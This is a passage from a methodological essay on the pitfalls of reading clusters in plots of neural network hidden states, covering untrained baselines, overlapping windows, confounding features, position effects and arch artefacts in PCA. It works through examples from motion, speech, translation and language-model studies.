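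| ARI (%) | 10 iterations | 4,000 iterations | 10,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, all 1,024 dimensions | 61 | 79 | 86 |
| Decoder, all 1,024 dimensions | 32 | 100 | 96 |
| Encoder, 3 dimensions | 52 | 56 | 59 |
| Decoder, 3 dimensions | 29 | 97 | 94 |

The raw joint data, which do not depend on training, scored 80 in all 54 dimensions and 59 in three.

The network after 10 iterations is a usable but imperfect substitute for an untrained one. The code for *Clustering and Recognition of Spatiotemporal Features through Interpretable Embedding* has a default learning rate of 0.001, at which the optimiser can move a weight by about 0.01 in ten steps. Weights in a layer of this size often start between about −0.03 and 0.03, so a change of 0.01 is not negligible. An untrained network would have been a cleaner baseline.

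The decoder learned its grouping. Its score rose from 32 to 100 by 4,000 iterations, while the joint data, the better of the two baselines, scored 80.

The encoder, by contrast, scored 61 almost from the start, and after 4,000 iterations it was still one point below the joint data. It passed them only at 10,000 iterations, by 6 points. A coloured plot of the encoder at 4,000 iterations might show 15 fairly good groups, but the movements would be no easier to tell apart than in the recordings. Even the 6-point lead may overstate what the encoder added, because the baseline used single time steps, while an encoder state depends on up to 50.

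The comparison with the joint data also puts the encoder at a disadvantage, because all the encoder's paths start from the same zero state. The first few states of different movements are therefore close together, however well the encoder separates them later. K-means treats each time step as a separate point, so these early states lower the encoder's score. Scoring only the encoder's last state for each input would avoid this problem.

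#### Whether the encoder's clustering changes

Su and Shlizerman write that the encoder trajectories are "not clustered well in any dimension" and that their clustering does not change significantly with training. This matches the three-dimensional scores, which rise by only 7 points and end level with the joint data, but not the score in the full hidden space, which rises by 25 points to 86. Most of the encoder's gain would therefore not show in three-dimensional plots.

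The journal version, Su and Shlizerman (2020), repeats the claim, but its new table makes it harder to defend. The encoder's score rises from 64.5 to 88.6 in the full space (standard deviations 4.2 and 8.8), from 63.0 to 81.9 in ten dimensions, and from 53.7 to 60.1 in three. Much of the improvement therefore lies in the fourth to tenth principal components, which a three-dimensional plot omits.

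The new figures also confirm that the encoder outscored the input only late in training. At 4,000 iterations, the encoder scored 76.8 and the joint data scored 75.3, a gap smaller than either standard deviation. The decoder scored 99.1 in the full space and 90.8 in three dimensions, although the text still gives the preprint's 100% and 97%.

#### Cluster separation as a sign of overfitting

Su and Shlizerman also propose using cluster separation to decide when to stop training. In their experiment, the decoder's clustering was best at about 4,000 iterations, when the error on held-out data was lowest. Both then got worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

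The evidence for this is thin. In the journal version, the decoder's score falls from 99.1 to 96.2, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 3.7, so the fall is within the noise. A score that starts at 99 also has almost no room to rise. The encoder's score rises by 12 points over the same iterations, so someone monitoring the encoder would conclude that training should continue.

When a model was trained on extra walking data, its decoder states followed the circular path typical of walking, whatever movement it received. Loss of separation can therefore reveal a severe failure, but this one came from unbalanced training data, not from training for too long. Error on held-out data is a better signal of ordinary overfitting because it measures the problem directly and, unlike the ARI, needs no movement labels.

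### Overlapping windows from one recording

Hidden states from time series can also cluster without any learning, because researchers often cut a recording into overlapping windows and treat each as a separate example. A recording of 1,000 frames contains 951 windows of 50 frames, but at most 20 that share no frames. Neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 frames, so almost any network, trained or not, gives them similar hidden states.

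t-SNE makes this especially visible. At a perplexity of 30, a window can find all its effective neighbours among windows that start no more than 15 frames earlier or later. Each recording can then form its own clump or string. If the data contain one recording per movement, colouring the points by movement produces a perfect match, even if the model has no notion of walking or sitting.

Su and Shlizerman's sampling does not rule this out. The dataset has seven actors, each of whom performs every movement twice. Six actors supplied the training data, so the test set has only two recordings of each movement, both by the seventh actor. Their published procedure takes one time series for each type of movement and clusters its individual time steps. They used sliding windows to draw the paths of whole recordings. The main text does not give how many recordings each ARI score is based on.

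The decoder learned to keep these series apart during training. Continuity within a recording cannot explain its result, because it scored only 32 after 10 iterations with the same kind of data. But if each movement came from one recording, we cannot tell from the ARI whether the model separates movements or only recordings. Continuity probably also helps the joint data reach 80, since consecutive poses are similar.

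Using both test recordings of each movement would help to settle this. Suppose a clustering method groups states perfectly by recording but uses no information about movement. With 15 clusters, it would pair the 30 recordings at random and get an ARI of about 48%. With only one recording per movement, it would get 100%. Holding out two or three actors would be even better, because it would show whether different people's walks share a cluster.

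In other datasets, the simplest precaution is to plot one window per recording. If that leaves too few points, the researcher can compute neighbours and silhouettes only between different recordings. When Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) compared pairs of speech samples in *Analyzing analytical methods*, they similarly used each sample in only one pair, because scores that share a sample are not independent.

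Continuity is sometimes legitimate information. In a second experiment, Su and Shlizerman clustered decoder states to divide long recordings into actions. They labelled 95.25% of the frames correctly, compared with 86.08% for the best earlier method. All 14 recordings were of one person, which is acceptable for segmenting that person's movements but gives little evidence about whether the clusters would apply to someone else.

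### When the input has clearer groups than the network

In one speech recognition study, the raw input had the clearest groups. Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, examined DeepSpeech2, a network that converts audio to letters through two convolutional layers and seven recurrent ones. They asked whether it had learned phones, the individual sounds of speech, even though its only training labels were written text.

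For each layer, they used k-means to divide more than 100,000 vectors into 500 clusters. They then plotted the cluster centres with t-SNE and coloured each centre by the most common phone in its cluster. The input layer, which contains only the loudness at each frequency, already had fairly clean groups. The lower layers of the network had no clear structure. Some groups, including one for "z", returned in the fourth and fifth recurrent layers and faded again in the sixth and seventh.

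Belinkov and Glass also trained classifiers on each layer. For most classes of sound, the classifier did worse with the fifth recurrent layer than with the input. The main exception was affricates, such as the "ch" in "church". These combine two sounds in sequence, so Belinkov and Glass suggest that the wider context available to the recurrent layers may help. Overall, the classifier results support a more modest reading than the one a paper could easily have reached by showing only the fifth recurrent layer, which is that the network had discovered phones.

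The decline in the upper layers may not be a fault. The network has to produce spelling, which doesn't always match sound. The "g" in "bought", for example, has no sound of its own. Layers near the output may therefore keep less information about sounds and more about letter sequences.

Two features of the method make the plots harder to interpret. Each point is an average of many vectors, which can hide overlap, as in the plots by Ning and colleagues. The most common phone in a cluster may also make up only a small part of it. When Belinkov and Glass removed clusters in which the most common phone covered less than 10–20% of the members, groups became easier to see in every layer.

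The raw input was also a weak baseline because each vector covered only one short slice of sound. Adding neighbouring slices raised classification accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points for both the raw input and the hidden layers, so a comparison should give both the same amount of context.

Belinkov and Glass did not compare their network with an untrained one, and Chrupała and colleagues found the same gap throughout this line of work. Chrupała's group therefore tested three speech models with both trained and random weights. In one model, a classifier that used states from single time steps identified phones only slightly better with trained weights than with random ones. When the group pooled the states over a whole utterance, the trained and untrained versions differed clearly in all three models. Whether a plot appears to show learning may therefore depend on whether its points are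 single states or averages.

### Untrained sentence encoders

Text can produce the same effect, especially when a network starts from good word embeddings. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) combined existing word embeddings into sentence vectors using encoders with only random weights. One multiplied each embedding by a random matrix and pooled the results. Another was an untrained LSTM, and a third was an echo state network, a random recurrent network designed so that the influence of old inputs fades.

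They compared the random encoders with two trained ones. InferSent was trained on labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought was trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences. On ten standard tasks, InferSent scored an average of 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder, while SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower. The comparison is not entirely fair to SkipThought, which used older embeddings.

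The gap depended on the feature. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on the sentence vectors.

| Feature | Random matrix | Untrained LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Singular or plural subject | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
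| Two clauses swapped | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

Tense and number depend largely on individual words, so the word embeddings already contain most of the information about them. A plot that separates past from present tense would therefore be poor evidence that the encoder had learned grammar. Word order is harder to detect, and SkipThought is clearly the best at it, but the echo state network still detected swapped words better than InferSent did.

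The plot by Sutskever and colleagues separates "Mary admires John" from "John admires Mary". An untrained LSTM would also give the two sentences different states, because its state depends on word order, so the separation is not evidence of learning. The plot also groups differently worded sentences with the same meaning, and that grouping is more likely to come from training. Running the same twelve phrases through the untrained network would have tested both claims.

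Wieting and Kiela averaged their random encoders over five seeds and recommend giving the baseline as many dimensions as the trained encoder. Using a random matrix to expand 300-dimensional embeddings to 4,096 dimensions was enough to raise their question-classification accuracy from 81.5% to 88.8%. Matching dimensions matters most for classifiers, which benefit from extra dimensions. A random matrix roughly preserves relative distances, so the expansion should have less effect on a silhouette score or a t-SNE plot.

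### Random weights in language models

Training makes a larger difference in some language-model studies. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched individual dimensions of three models for readable features and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained copies. The paper attributes the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projections.

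Small effects in an untrained model can also appear by chance when a researcher tests many components or plots. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a transformer language model, with randomised weights. Several principal components still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the 5% significance level. The paper notes that these correlations would probably disappear after a correction for the number of components tested. Similarly, if a researcher tests 198 plots for a match with a meaningless label, about ten will pass at the 5% level.

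Besides randomising every weight, the paper suggests randomising one block of layers at a time, which can show where a grouping arises, or using partly trained checkpoints, which can show when it arises. It also suggests randomly rotating the hidden vectors, but this would not help here because a rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so PCA and t-SNE would show the same groups.

A model that fails to beat these baselines may still have learned a great deal. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested linear probes for drug-likeness on a network that generates molecules. The probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Yet only the trained network could generate high-scoring molecules that chemists could synthesise, so training had changed the network in a way the probes did not detect.

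## Whether the clusters follow the named feature or something correlated with it

Even a grouping that the model did learn can be mislabelled. If hidden states cluster by a feature F, and another property C (a confound) varies with F in the sample, the clusters will match C as well. Colouring the points by F cannot show whether the clusters follow F or C. If the clusters still match F among inputs that all have the same value of C, they reflect F and not C.

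### Questions and question marks

Suppose a researcher collects 100 questions and 100 statements. Five of the questions come from chat messages and have no question mark. Five of the statements end with a question mark because they end with a title, as in "Her first book was *Who Is Next?*"

| | With question mark | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 95 | 5 |
| Statements | 5 | 95 |

Suppose the hidden states form two clusters that depend only on whether the sentence has a question mark. The clusters match the sentence type in 190 of 200 cases, an ARI of 81%. Those 190 cases can't show whether the model has encoded sentence type or only the mark, because both predict the same cluster, though many readers would conclude that it has encoded the difference between questions and statements. The predictions differ only for the other ten sentences, and all ten are in the cluster that the mark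 predicts. Among the 100 sentences with a question mark, the ARI for sentence type is 0 because they are all in the same cluster.

The researcher needs more sentences with the rare combinations of mark and type. With 50 sentences in each cell of the table, clusters that follow only the mark would agree with the type in 100 of 200 cases, which is chance. A bigger sample with the same proportions would still give 95% agreement.

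Even this result would apply only to the clusters. The model might also encode the sentence type in a direction with little variance, as with tense in the earlier PCA example.

### True and false answers

Confounds are harder to spot when the feature is abstract. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) looked for a signal of truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models read questions or claims with answers supplied by the datasets, so the label describes the text and not the model's own behaviour. Aiersilan recorded each layer's hidden state at the last token of the answer.

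There were four datasets of up to 400 items each. TruthfulQA pairs correct answers with wrong ones that resemble common human errors. HaluEval-QA supplies a background passage, and its hallucinated answers come from GPT-style models. FEVER contains claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The fourth is a synthetic set of simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets.

Linear probes detected the true answers with an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Aiersilan also computed a separation ratio, which divides the distance between the average true and average false vectors by the spread within each group. Each cell below gives the best AUROC, then the layer where the separation ratio peaked.

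| Dataset | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.914, layer 14 | 0.904, layer 0 | 0.915, layer 19 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.998, layer 32 | 0.998, layer 0 | 0.997, layer 0 |
| FEVER | 0.955, layer 0 | 0.960, layer 0 | 0.921, layer 0 |
| Synthetic | 1.000, layer 12 | 0.998, layer 14 | 1.000, layer 18 |

In six of the twelve cases, the ratio was highest at layer 0, the embedding. A token's embedding is the same whether it ends a true or a false answer, so a difference between the averages at this layer can only mean that true and false answers tend to end in different tokens. Aiersilan attributes these peaks to "lexical-identity effects". The PCA and t-SNE plots at layer 0 show heavily overlapping clouds.

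The main text, however, describes the ratio as rising through the early layers and levelling off at the layers where the probes perform best. Both descriptions can be true only if the ratio starts high, falls, and then rises to a plateau below its starting value.

The synthetic set controls for wording better than the others. Its statements come in pairs that differ in one word, such as "Paris" or "Berlin" as the capital of France. If "Berlin" also appears as the correct answer for Germany, the word alone does little to predict whether a statement is true. This may be why the ratio never peaked at layer 0 on this set.

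The near-perfect probe scores could also come from the probe recognising statements it saw in training. The set has 400 items but draws on 78 facts with two statements each, or 156 statements. Unless the program writes several versions of each fact, many test statements also appear in the training data.

On the other datasets, the probes improved from the early to the middle layers, so the last token alone does not explain their success, though style or length still might. On HaluEval-QA, a single number that measures how widely the last token spreads its attention in the first block reached an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the evidence when the passage supports the answer. But attention can also spread more widely over a longer text, and the hallucinated answers may be longer.

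At the layers where the probes did best on TruthfulQA, the t-SNE plots for Llama and Qwen show two distinct clusters, which Aiersilan takes as confirmation of a genuine separation. The plots support a difference between the two sets of vectors, but something correlated with truth could produce the same clusters. A better test, which Aiersilan leaves for future work, would be to train the probe on one dataset and apply it to another, since two datasets are less likely to share the same accidental cues.

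### Five layers against thirty-two

A confound can also enter when researchers build the table of hidden states. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) prompted language models with false claims attached to invented citations, then used GPT-4.1 to label the responses as hallucinated or not. For the cluster analysis, they took one vector from each of 32 layers for each non-hallucinated response, but vectors from only five layers for each hallucinated one. Those five were the layers whose attention correlated most strongly with GPT-4.1's token labels, so they differed between responses.

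Mao and colleagues reduced the vectors to 100 principal components and clustered them with k-means. The plot was horn-shaped, which they attributed to how the vectors change from layer to layer, and they included a second copy with the points coloured by layer. They saw no obvious pattern in the clusters, although two seemed to have a slightly higher hallucination rate than the rest.

The uneven sampling could produce such a difference without any help from the vectors. Suppose there are equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated responses. Hallucinated vectors then make up 5/37 of the table, or 13.5%. If a particular layer is among the chosen five for a fraction $q$ of the hallucinated responses, their share of that layer's vectors is

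$$\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

For a layer chosen 80% of the time, this is 44%, and for one chosen 5% of the time, it is under 5%. A cluster of vectors from one layer would therefore seem strongly or weakly linked to hallucination just because of how often that layer was chosen.

The clusters probably track the layer, because the horn follows the layers and k-means divides it into sections. An adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and layers would show whether they do, but Mao and colleagues do not report one.

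They also chose the number of clusters that brought the clusters' hallucination rates closest, on average, to 0% or 100%. This is a problem because it favours small clusters. If every vector had its own cluster, every rate would be exactly 0% or 100%. A fairer analysis would take all 32 layers from both kinds of response, cluster each layer separately, and repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels.

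### Language or meaning in a translation system

Two sentences in different languages usually differ in meaning as well, so a researcher needs translations of the same sentences to tell whether the hidden states cluster by language or by meaning.

Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) had such translations in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*. They trained single encoder-decoder models on several languages, using a token at the start of the input to indicate the target language. The models could also translate between languages never paired in training, such as Portuguese to Spanish (zero-shot translation). Johnson and colleagues argued that the models had learned a form of interlingua, a representation of meaning shared across languages.

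Their main evidence was a t-SNE plot of a model trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They took 74 sentences that existed in all three languages and translated each version into the other two, which gave 444 translations. At every step, the decoder receives a context vector, a weighted average of the encoder's hidden states. They used t-SNE to plot all 9,978 context vectors from these translations in three dimensions.

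When Johnson and colleagues coloured the points by sentence, most clusters had a single colour. They then enlarged the cluster for a sentence about the height of the stratosphere and recoloured it by source language. It contained points from all three languages.

This design is better than most because it uses matched sentences and recolours the same plot by the rival property. If the encoder had kept the languages far apart, the points would have clustered by language. But the plot shows only that differences between the 74 sentences are larger than differences between the languages. The languages could still be easy to tell apart within each cluster, which would be impossible with a strict interlingua.

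Sentences matched for meaning also share some wording. Johnson and colleagues note that numbers, names and dates are often written with the same characters even in languages with different scripts, and the stratosphere sentence contains "10km" and "50km". Sequence position may also contribute to the clustering, since neighbouring steps of a translation tend to have similar context vectors.

The paper also includes a counterexample. In a model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, many zero-shot translations from Portuguese to Spanish formed a large region separate from other translations with the same meaning. Using the original 1,024-number vectors, Johnson and colleagues found that the farther a zero-shot translation was from a trained translation of the same sentence, the lower its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation (correlation −0.42). They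 nevertheless write in their conclusion that "visual interpretation" shows an interlingua "between all involved language pairs".

#### Later measurements

Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, including Johnson, were later more sceptical in *The Missing Ingredient in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (2019). They trained a model on English–French and English–German translation. For 100 matched sentences, they compared the context vectors the decoder received when it produced the same translation from two source languages. The vectors became more similar during training, but the improvement stalled.

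When translating German directly into French, the model produced French only 60% of the time. Its BLEU score was 17.0, compared with 26.3 when it translated through English. Training the encoder to give matched sentences similar representations raised the direct score to about 26. Without this training, the model had evidently not learned a fully shared representation.

Some pairs of languages share more than others. *Viewing Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation Through a Representational Lens* (Stap, Niculae and Monz, 2023) compared context vectors for 2,009 matched sentences translated into English. The average cosine similarity between French and Portuguese was 0.86, but Tamil was not highly similar to any of the languages with plenty of training data.

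Languages may also cluster because they share a script. Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, studied a model trained on 103 languages and plotted one point per language. For the Slavic and Turkic languages, they compared grouping by family with grouping by script. Both groupings were visible in the embeddings, but by the top of the encoder the languages grouped less by script and more by family.

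Serbian and Croatian are very similar languages, but in this dataset they use different scripts and have no word pieces in common. They were each other's nearest neighbours even at the embedding layer, so shared tokens cannot explain why they are close.

However, the similarity score behind these plots ignores any constant shift between two sets of vectors, so two languages could receive a perfect score and still be easy to tell apart.

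In *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024) traced a disagreement between earlier studies to the target language. Some studies had used t-SNE plots to argue that encoders align source languages by meaning, while others had used similarity scores to argue that encoder states group by target language. They varied the source and target languages separately. In the last two layers of a six-layer encoder, the target language affected the states more than the source language did. Different source languages did align by meaning, but only within the region for a given target language. Both patterns are therefore real, but neither shows that all languages share a single space.

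### Mixed colours in the middle layers

The same question has come up with language models. In a September 2026 study of questions in five languages, Shao and colleagues plotted every layer of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP on four datasets, producing 720 plots. The points cluster by language in layers near the input and output and mix in the middle layers. Shao and colleagues conclude that the middle layers abstract away from the surface form of the language.

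The languages do mix in the middle layers, but those layers may still encode which language the input is in. In one comparison of English and Chinese versions of the same questions in Llama, the average cosine similarity peaked at 0.85, in the thirteenth layer. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.85 are more than half that length apart, a gap large enough that the two languages could still differ consistently.

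Colours marking language can mix in a plot even when the hidden vectors encode the language. Suppose translating a question always moves its hidden vector by 2 units in the same direction, perpendicular to all differences in meaning. The position along that direction then identifies the language without error. But the shift adds only 4 to the squared distance between two questions in different languages. If the squared distances between questions in the same language range from 25 to 225, an extra 4 hardly changes which questions are neighbours, so the colours mix in a t-SNE plot. A PCA plot could omit the language direction, just as it omitted tense in the earlier example.

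Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, found a similar arrangement in a real model. After they subtracted each language's average vector, the languages occupied similar subspaces. But the averages differed, and the axes that carried information about language stayed fairly stable across the middle layers.

Shao and colleagues did not test whether language can be read from their model's middle layers. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested this on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and averaged the token vectors of each sentence. In each of layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of the sentences were closer to the average vector of their own language than to those of the other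 two. A linear classifier for about 200 languages had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.91 in the first layer and 0.88 in the eighth.

Language is therefore readable throughout this model. The result probably also holds for the larger models of Shao and colleagues, but they used the last position instead of an average over tokens. An average keeps more information about the words, so a classifier could identify Portuguese just from traces of Portuguese words that survive from the embeddings.

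A further experiment by Martins and Dunn addresses this objection. They collected 70 sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". They put a Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one and averaged only the vectors of the ambiguous sentence, whose words stayed the same. The introductory sentence shifted this average relative to the language centres, much less in the first and last layers than in the layers between. This suggests that the middle layers also represent the language of the context. However, the introductory sentences were not all translations of each other, so differences in their content may explain part of the shift.

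### Separating a feature from its rivals

Recolouring the plot by each rival property is the easiest check because it needs no new data. But two strongly correlated properties give nearly the same picture. In the question-mark example, switching from sentence type to punctuation would change the colour of only ten of the 200 points, so it helps to give the cases where the two properties disagree their own symbol. Computing an ARI for each property on the full vectors makes the comparison more precise.

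Shuffling the labels is a standard test, but an ordinary shuffle tests only whether the match between clusters and labels is due to chance. If the researcher shuffled the labels "question" and "statement" over all 200 sentences, the ARI would fall from 81% to about 0, and the clusters would seem to follow sentence type. The researcher should instead shuffle the labels separately among sentences with a question mark and sentences without one. Each group then keeps its 95 to 5 split, so the ARI is 81% after every shuffle. The original labels do no better than the shuffled ones, so the clusters contain no information about sentence type beyond the punctuation. The corresponding test for Mao and colleagues' data would be to shuffle the hallucination labels within each layer.

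Crossed inputs, with equal numbers of every combination of the two features, are better still because they remove the correlation. If some combinations are rare in natural data, a researcher can make matched examples by changing one feature. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this for language and script in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converting sentences in Hindi and other languages to the Latin alphabet. They then identified the units in Llama-3.2-1B that respond mainly to one language. The sets of units for the original and converted texts typically overlapped by less than 30%, while shuffling the word order changed the sets much less. Many units that seem to detect Hindi may therefore detect its script.

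Changing one property often changes others. Hindi in Latin letters splits into different tokens than Hindi in Devanagari and is probably rarer in training data, so script may not explain the whole difference between them. Comparing two languages that share a script avoids this problem. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) added an English and Spanish pair to its study of English and Chinese for this reason.

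Some properties always vary together in the available data. In the classifier experiment by Martins and Dunn, Thai was the only language in Thai script, and it scored 0.99 or 1.00 in every layer. Hindi, which shares its script with several other languages in the data, scored only 0.74 to 0.77. A tight cluster of Thai sentences in a plot of these hidden states could reflect either the language or just the script, and it would be impossible to tell which by selecting different sentences from the same dataset.

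## Position in the sequence and curves produced by smooth change

Position in the sequence is a likely confound whenever the plotted hidden states come from more than one time step, because hidden states tend to change as a sequence goes on, whatever it contains. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example from language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written words. In the PCA plot for one such model, COCONUT, early reasoning steps form a lower group and late steps an upper group, with the middle steps connecting them. The average paths for correct and incorrect answers nearly overlap. The plot therefore shows how far the reasoning has progressed but not whether it is correct, although other components might show that.

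Recurrent networks usually start every sequence in the same state, as in the movement experiments by Su and Shlizerman, and then move away from it. Transformers receive information about each token's position. Neighbouring states also resemble each other, because a recurrent network computes $h_t$ from $h_{t-1}$, and neighbouring tokens in a transformer have almost the same context.

### Splitting a hidden state into three parts

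Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, separate the effect of position from the effect of the input. They write each hidden state as

$$h_t=\mu_t+\chi_x+\Delta h_t.$$

The position part $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state $h_t$ over all sequences that reach step $t$. The input part $\chi_x$ is the average of $h_t-\mu_t$ over every occurrence of the element $x$. The remainder $\Delta h_t$ contains everything else, such as the influence of earlier words.

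Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 3 for word A and 1 for word B at step 1, and 9 for A and 3 for B at step 2. The position parts are the averages over the two words at each step, 2 and 6. A exceeds them by 1 and 3, which average to 2, so its input part is 2, and B's is −2. Subtracting both parts from A's values leaves remainders of −1 and 1. They are not zero because the difference between the words grows from 2 to 6, whereas adding a position part to an input part gives the same difference at every step.

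Aitken and colleagues applied this to encoder-decoders with attention, where the decoder gives most weight to the encoder states that have the largest dot product with its own state. The simplest task was to replace each word with a fixed counterpart, such as a letter with its number in the alphabet. The words were random and independent of each other, so the content did not depend on position.

In the recurrent network with attention, the position parts of the encoder states formed an approximate circle in a PCA plot, and those of the decoder states formed a matching circle. An encoder state was close to $\mu_t+\chi_x$, and a decoder state was close to $\mu_s$ alone, where $s$ is the output step. The decoder used its position to find the encoder state at the same step, and that state supplied the word. If a researcher coloured the decoder states by output word, the colours would mix, even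 though the network as a whole translates the words.

A round path suits this kind of attention because it makes the dot product largest for matching steps. On a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, the dot product of two points is $r^2$ times the cosine of the angle between them. On a straight line leading away from the origin, the dot product would always be largest for the farthest step. When Aitken and colleagues reversed the order of the output, one of the two paths flipped, so the first decoder step lined up with the last encoder step. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, position contributed almost nothing to the attention.

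They also trained a recurrent encoder-decoder without attention on the word-replacement task. Its hidden states formed one cluster per time step, with the clusters for adjacent steps closest together. A plot of these states therefore shows clear groups that don't correspond to any property of the words. The decomposition explained little else about this network, because each state has to carry information about many earlier words, and that information ends up in the remainder.

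### Subtracting the mean at each position

Subtracting the position mean $\mu_t$ from every hidden state removes the average effect of position and can change a PCA plot completely. Suppose the position means trace an arch with variance 16 along one direction and 4 along another. Nouns are at +1 and verbs at −1 along a third direction, in equal numbers at every position, and other variation adds a variance of 0.1 along each of ten more directions.

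| | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 22 | 2 |
| Plotted components | position, position | noun or verb, other variation |
| Explained variance | 91% | 55% |
| Nouns and verbs in the plot | mixed along an arch | two separate groups |

The effect of subtracting the position mean depends on the task. Aitken and colleagues measured how much the hidden states for the same input word varied before and after the subtraction. On a set of artificial commands, in which "run twice" becomes "RUN RUN", the variance fell by 90% in the recurrent network with attention and by 95% in a network with attention but no recurrence. On English-to-French translation, it fell by only 8% and 25%, respectively. A PCA plot of one word's states would therefore mostly show position for the commands, but not for translation.

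With position removed, the recurrent network's states for "twice" formed three clusters, one for each preceding verb. The network without recurrence had a single cluster for "twice" because its encoder had no access to the preceding verb. This use of a plot is convincing because the two designs differ in exactly the way that should produce the difference in clusters.

Subtracting the mean hidden state at each step can also remove the feature of interest. If most sentences in the sample start with a noun, the mean at step 1 contains much of what distinguishes nouns from verbs. If the Hindi sentences are longer than the English ones, the means at late steps come only from Hindi, and subtracting them removes information about language. It is safer to use sequences of equal length and the same number from each group.

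Neighbouring states in a sequence remain similar after the subtraction, because a sequence that is above the average at one step is usually still above it at the next. Therefore, the earlier precaution of comparing states only between different recordings still applies.

### Why ordered data bends into an arch

PCA often turns data with a simple order into a curve. De Bodt and colleagues list several studies of such artefacts, including one by Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) on votes in the US House of Representatives. That study used multidimensional scaling, which places points according to the distances between them and is equivalent to PCA when the distances are Euclidean. The legislators fell along horseshoes because they had a single underlying order and the distances were accurate only between close neighbours. Legislators far apart in the order disagree on nearly everything, so the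 distance between them stops growing, and a straight line cannot show distances that level off.

A random walk bends for a similar reason. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that moves by adding an independent random vector at every step. When there are many more dimensions than steps, these vectors are almost perpendicular to each other. If each has length 1, the states at steps $s$ and $t$ are about $\sqrt{|s-t|}$ apart, by Pythagoras' theorem. States 100 steps apart are therefore only about ten times as far apart as neighbouring states.

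PCA can find the positions of the $n$ states along each component from the dot products between the centred states. A random walk adds up steps, and taking differences undoes the sum. The positions $u_1,\dots,u_n$ along a component with singular value $\sigma$ therefore satisfy

$$-u_{t-1}+2u_t-u_{t+1}=\frac{u_t}{\sigma^2},$$

with $u_0=u_1$ and $u_{n+1}=u_n$ at the two ends. Cosine waves solve this equation:

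$$u_t=\cos\frac{\pi k(t-\tfrac12)}{n},\qquad \sigma_k^2=\frac{1}{2-2\cos(\pi k/n)}\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The approximation holds when $k$ is small compared with $n$. Since $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, component $k$ explains a fraction $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance in a long walk.

| Component | Shape over the sequence | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half a wave | 60.8% | 60.8% |
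| 2 | one wave | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | one and a half waves | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | two waves | 3.8% | 86.5% |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say the first two components together explain about 80% of the variance, but their formula gives 76%. Their expression for the total variance also omits the centring, but this doesn't affect the result because they then require the shares to add up to 1. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted shares and waves.

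The usual PCA plot of such a walk is a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$. The arch is twice as wide as it is tall and turns exactly halfway through the sequence. In a plot of components 2 and 3, the path crosses itself, forming a loop. A viewer could easily mistake the turn for a change of strategy, and an explained variance of 76% would make it look reliable. The loop could pass for a cycle, although its two components explain only 22% of the variance. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns about such turning points in its own plots of how networks change during training. It treats one trend as meaningful only because a separate measure of the networks' errors agrees with it.

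#### When hidden states behave like a random walk

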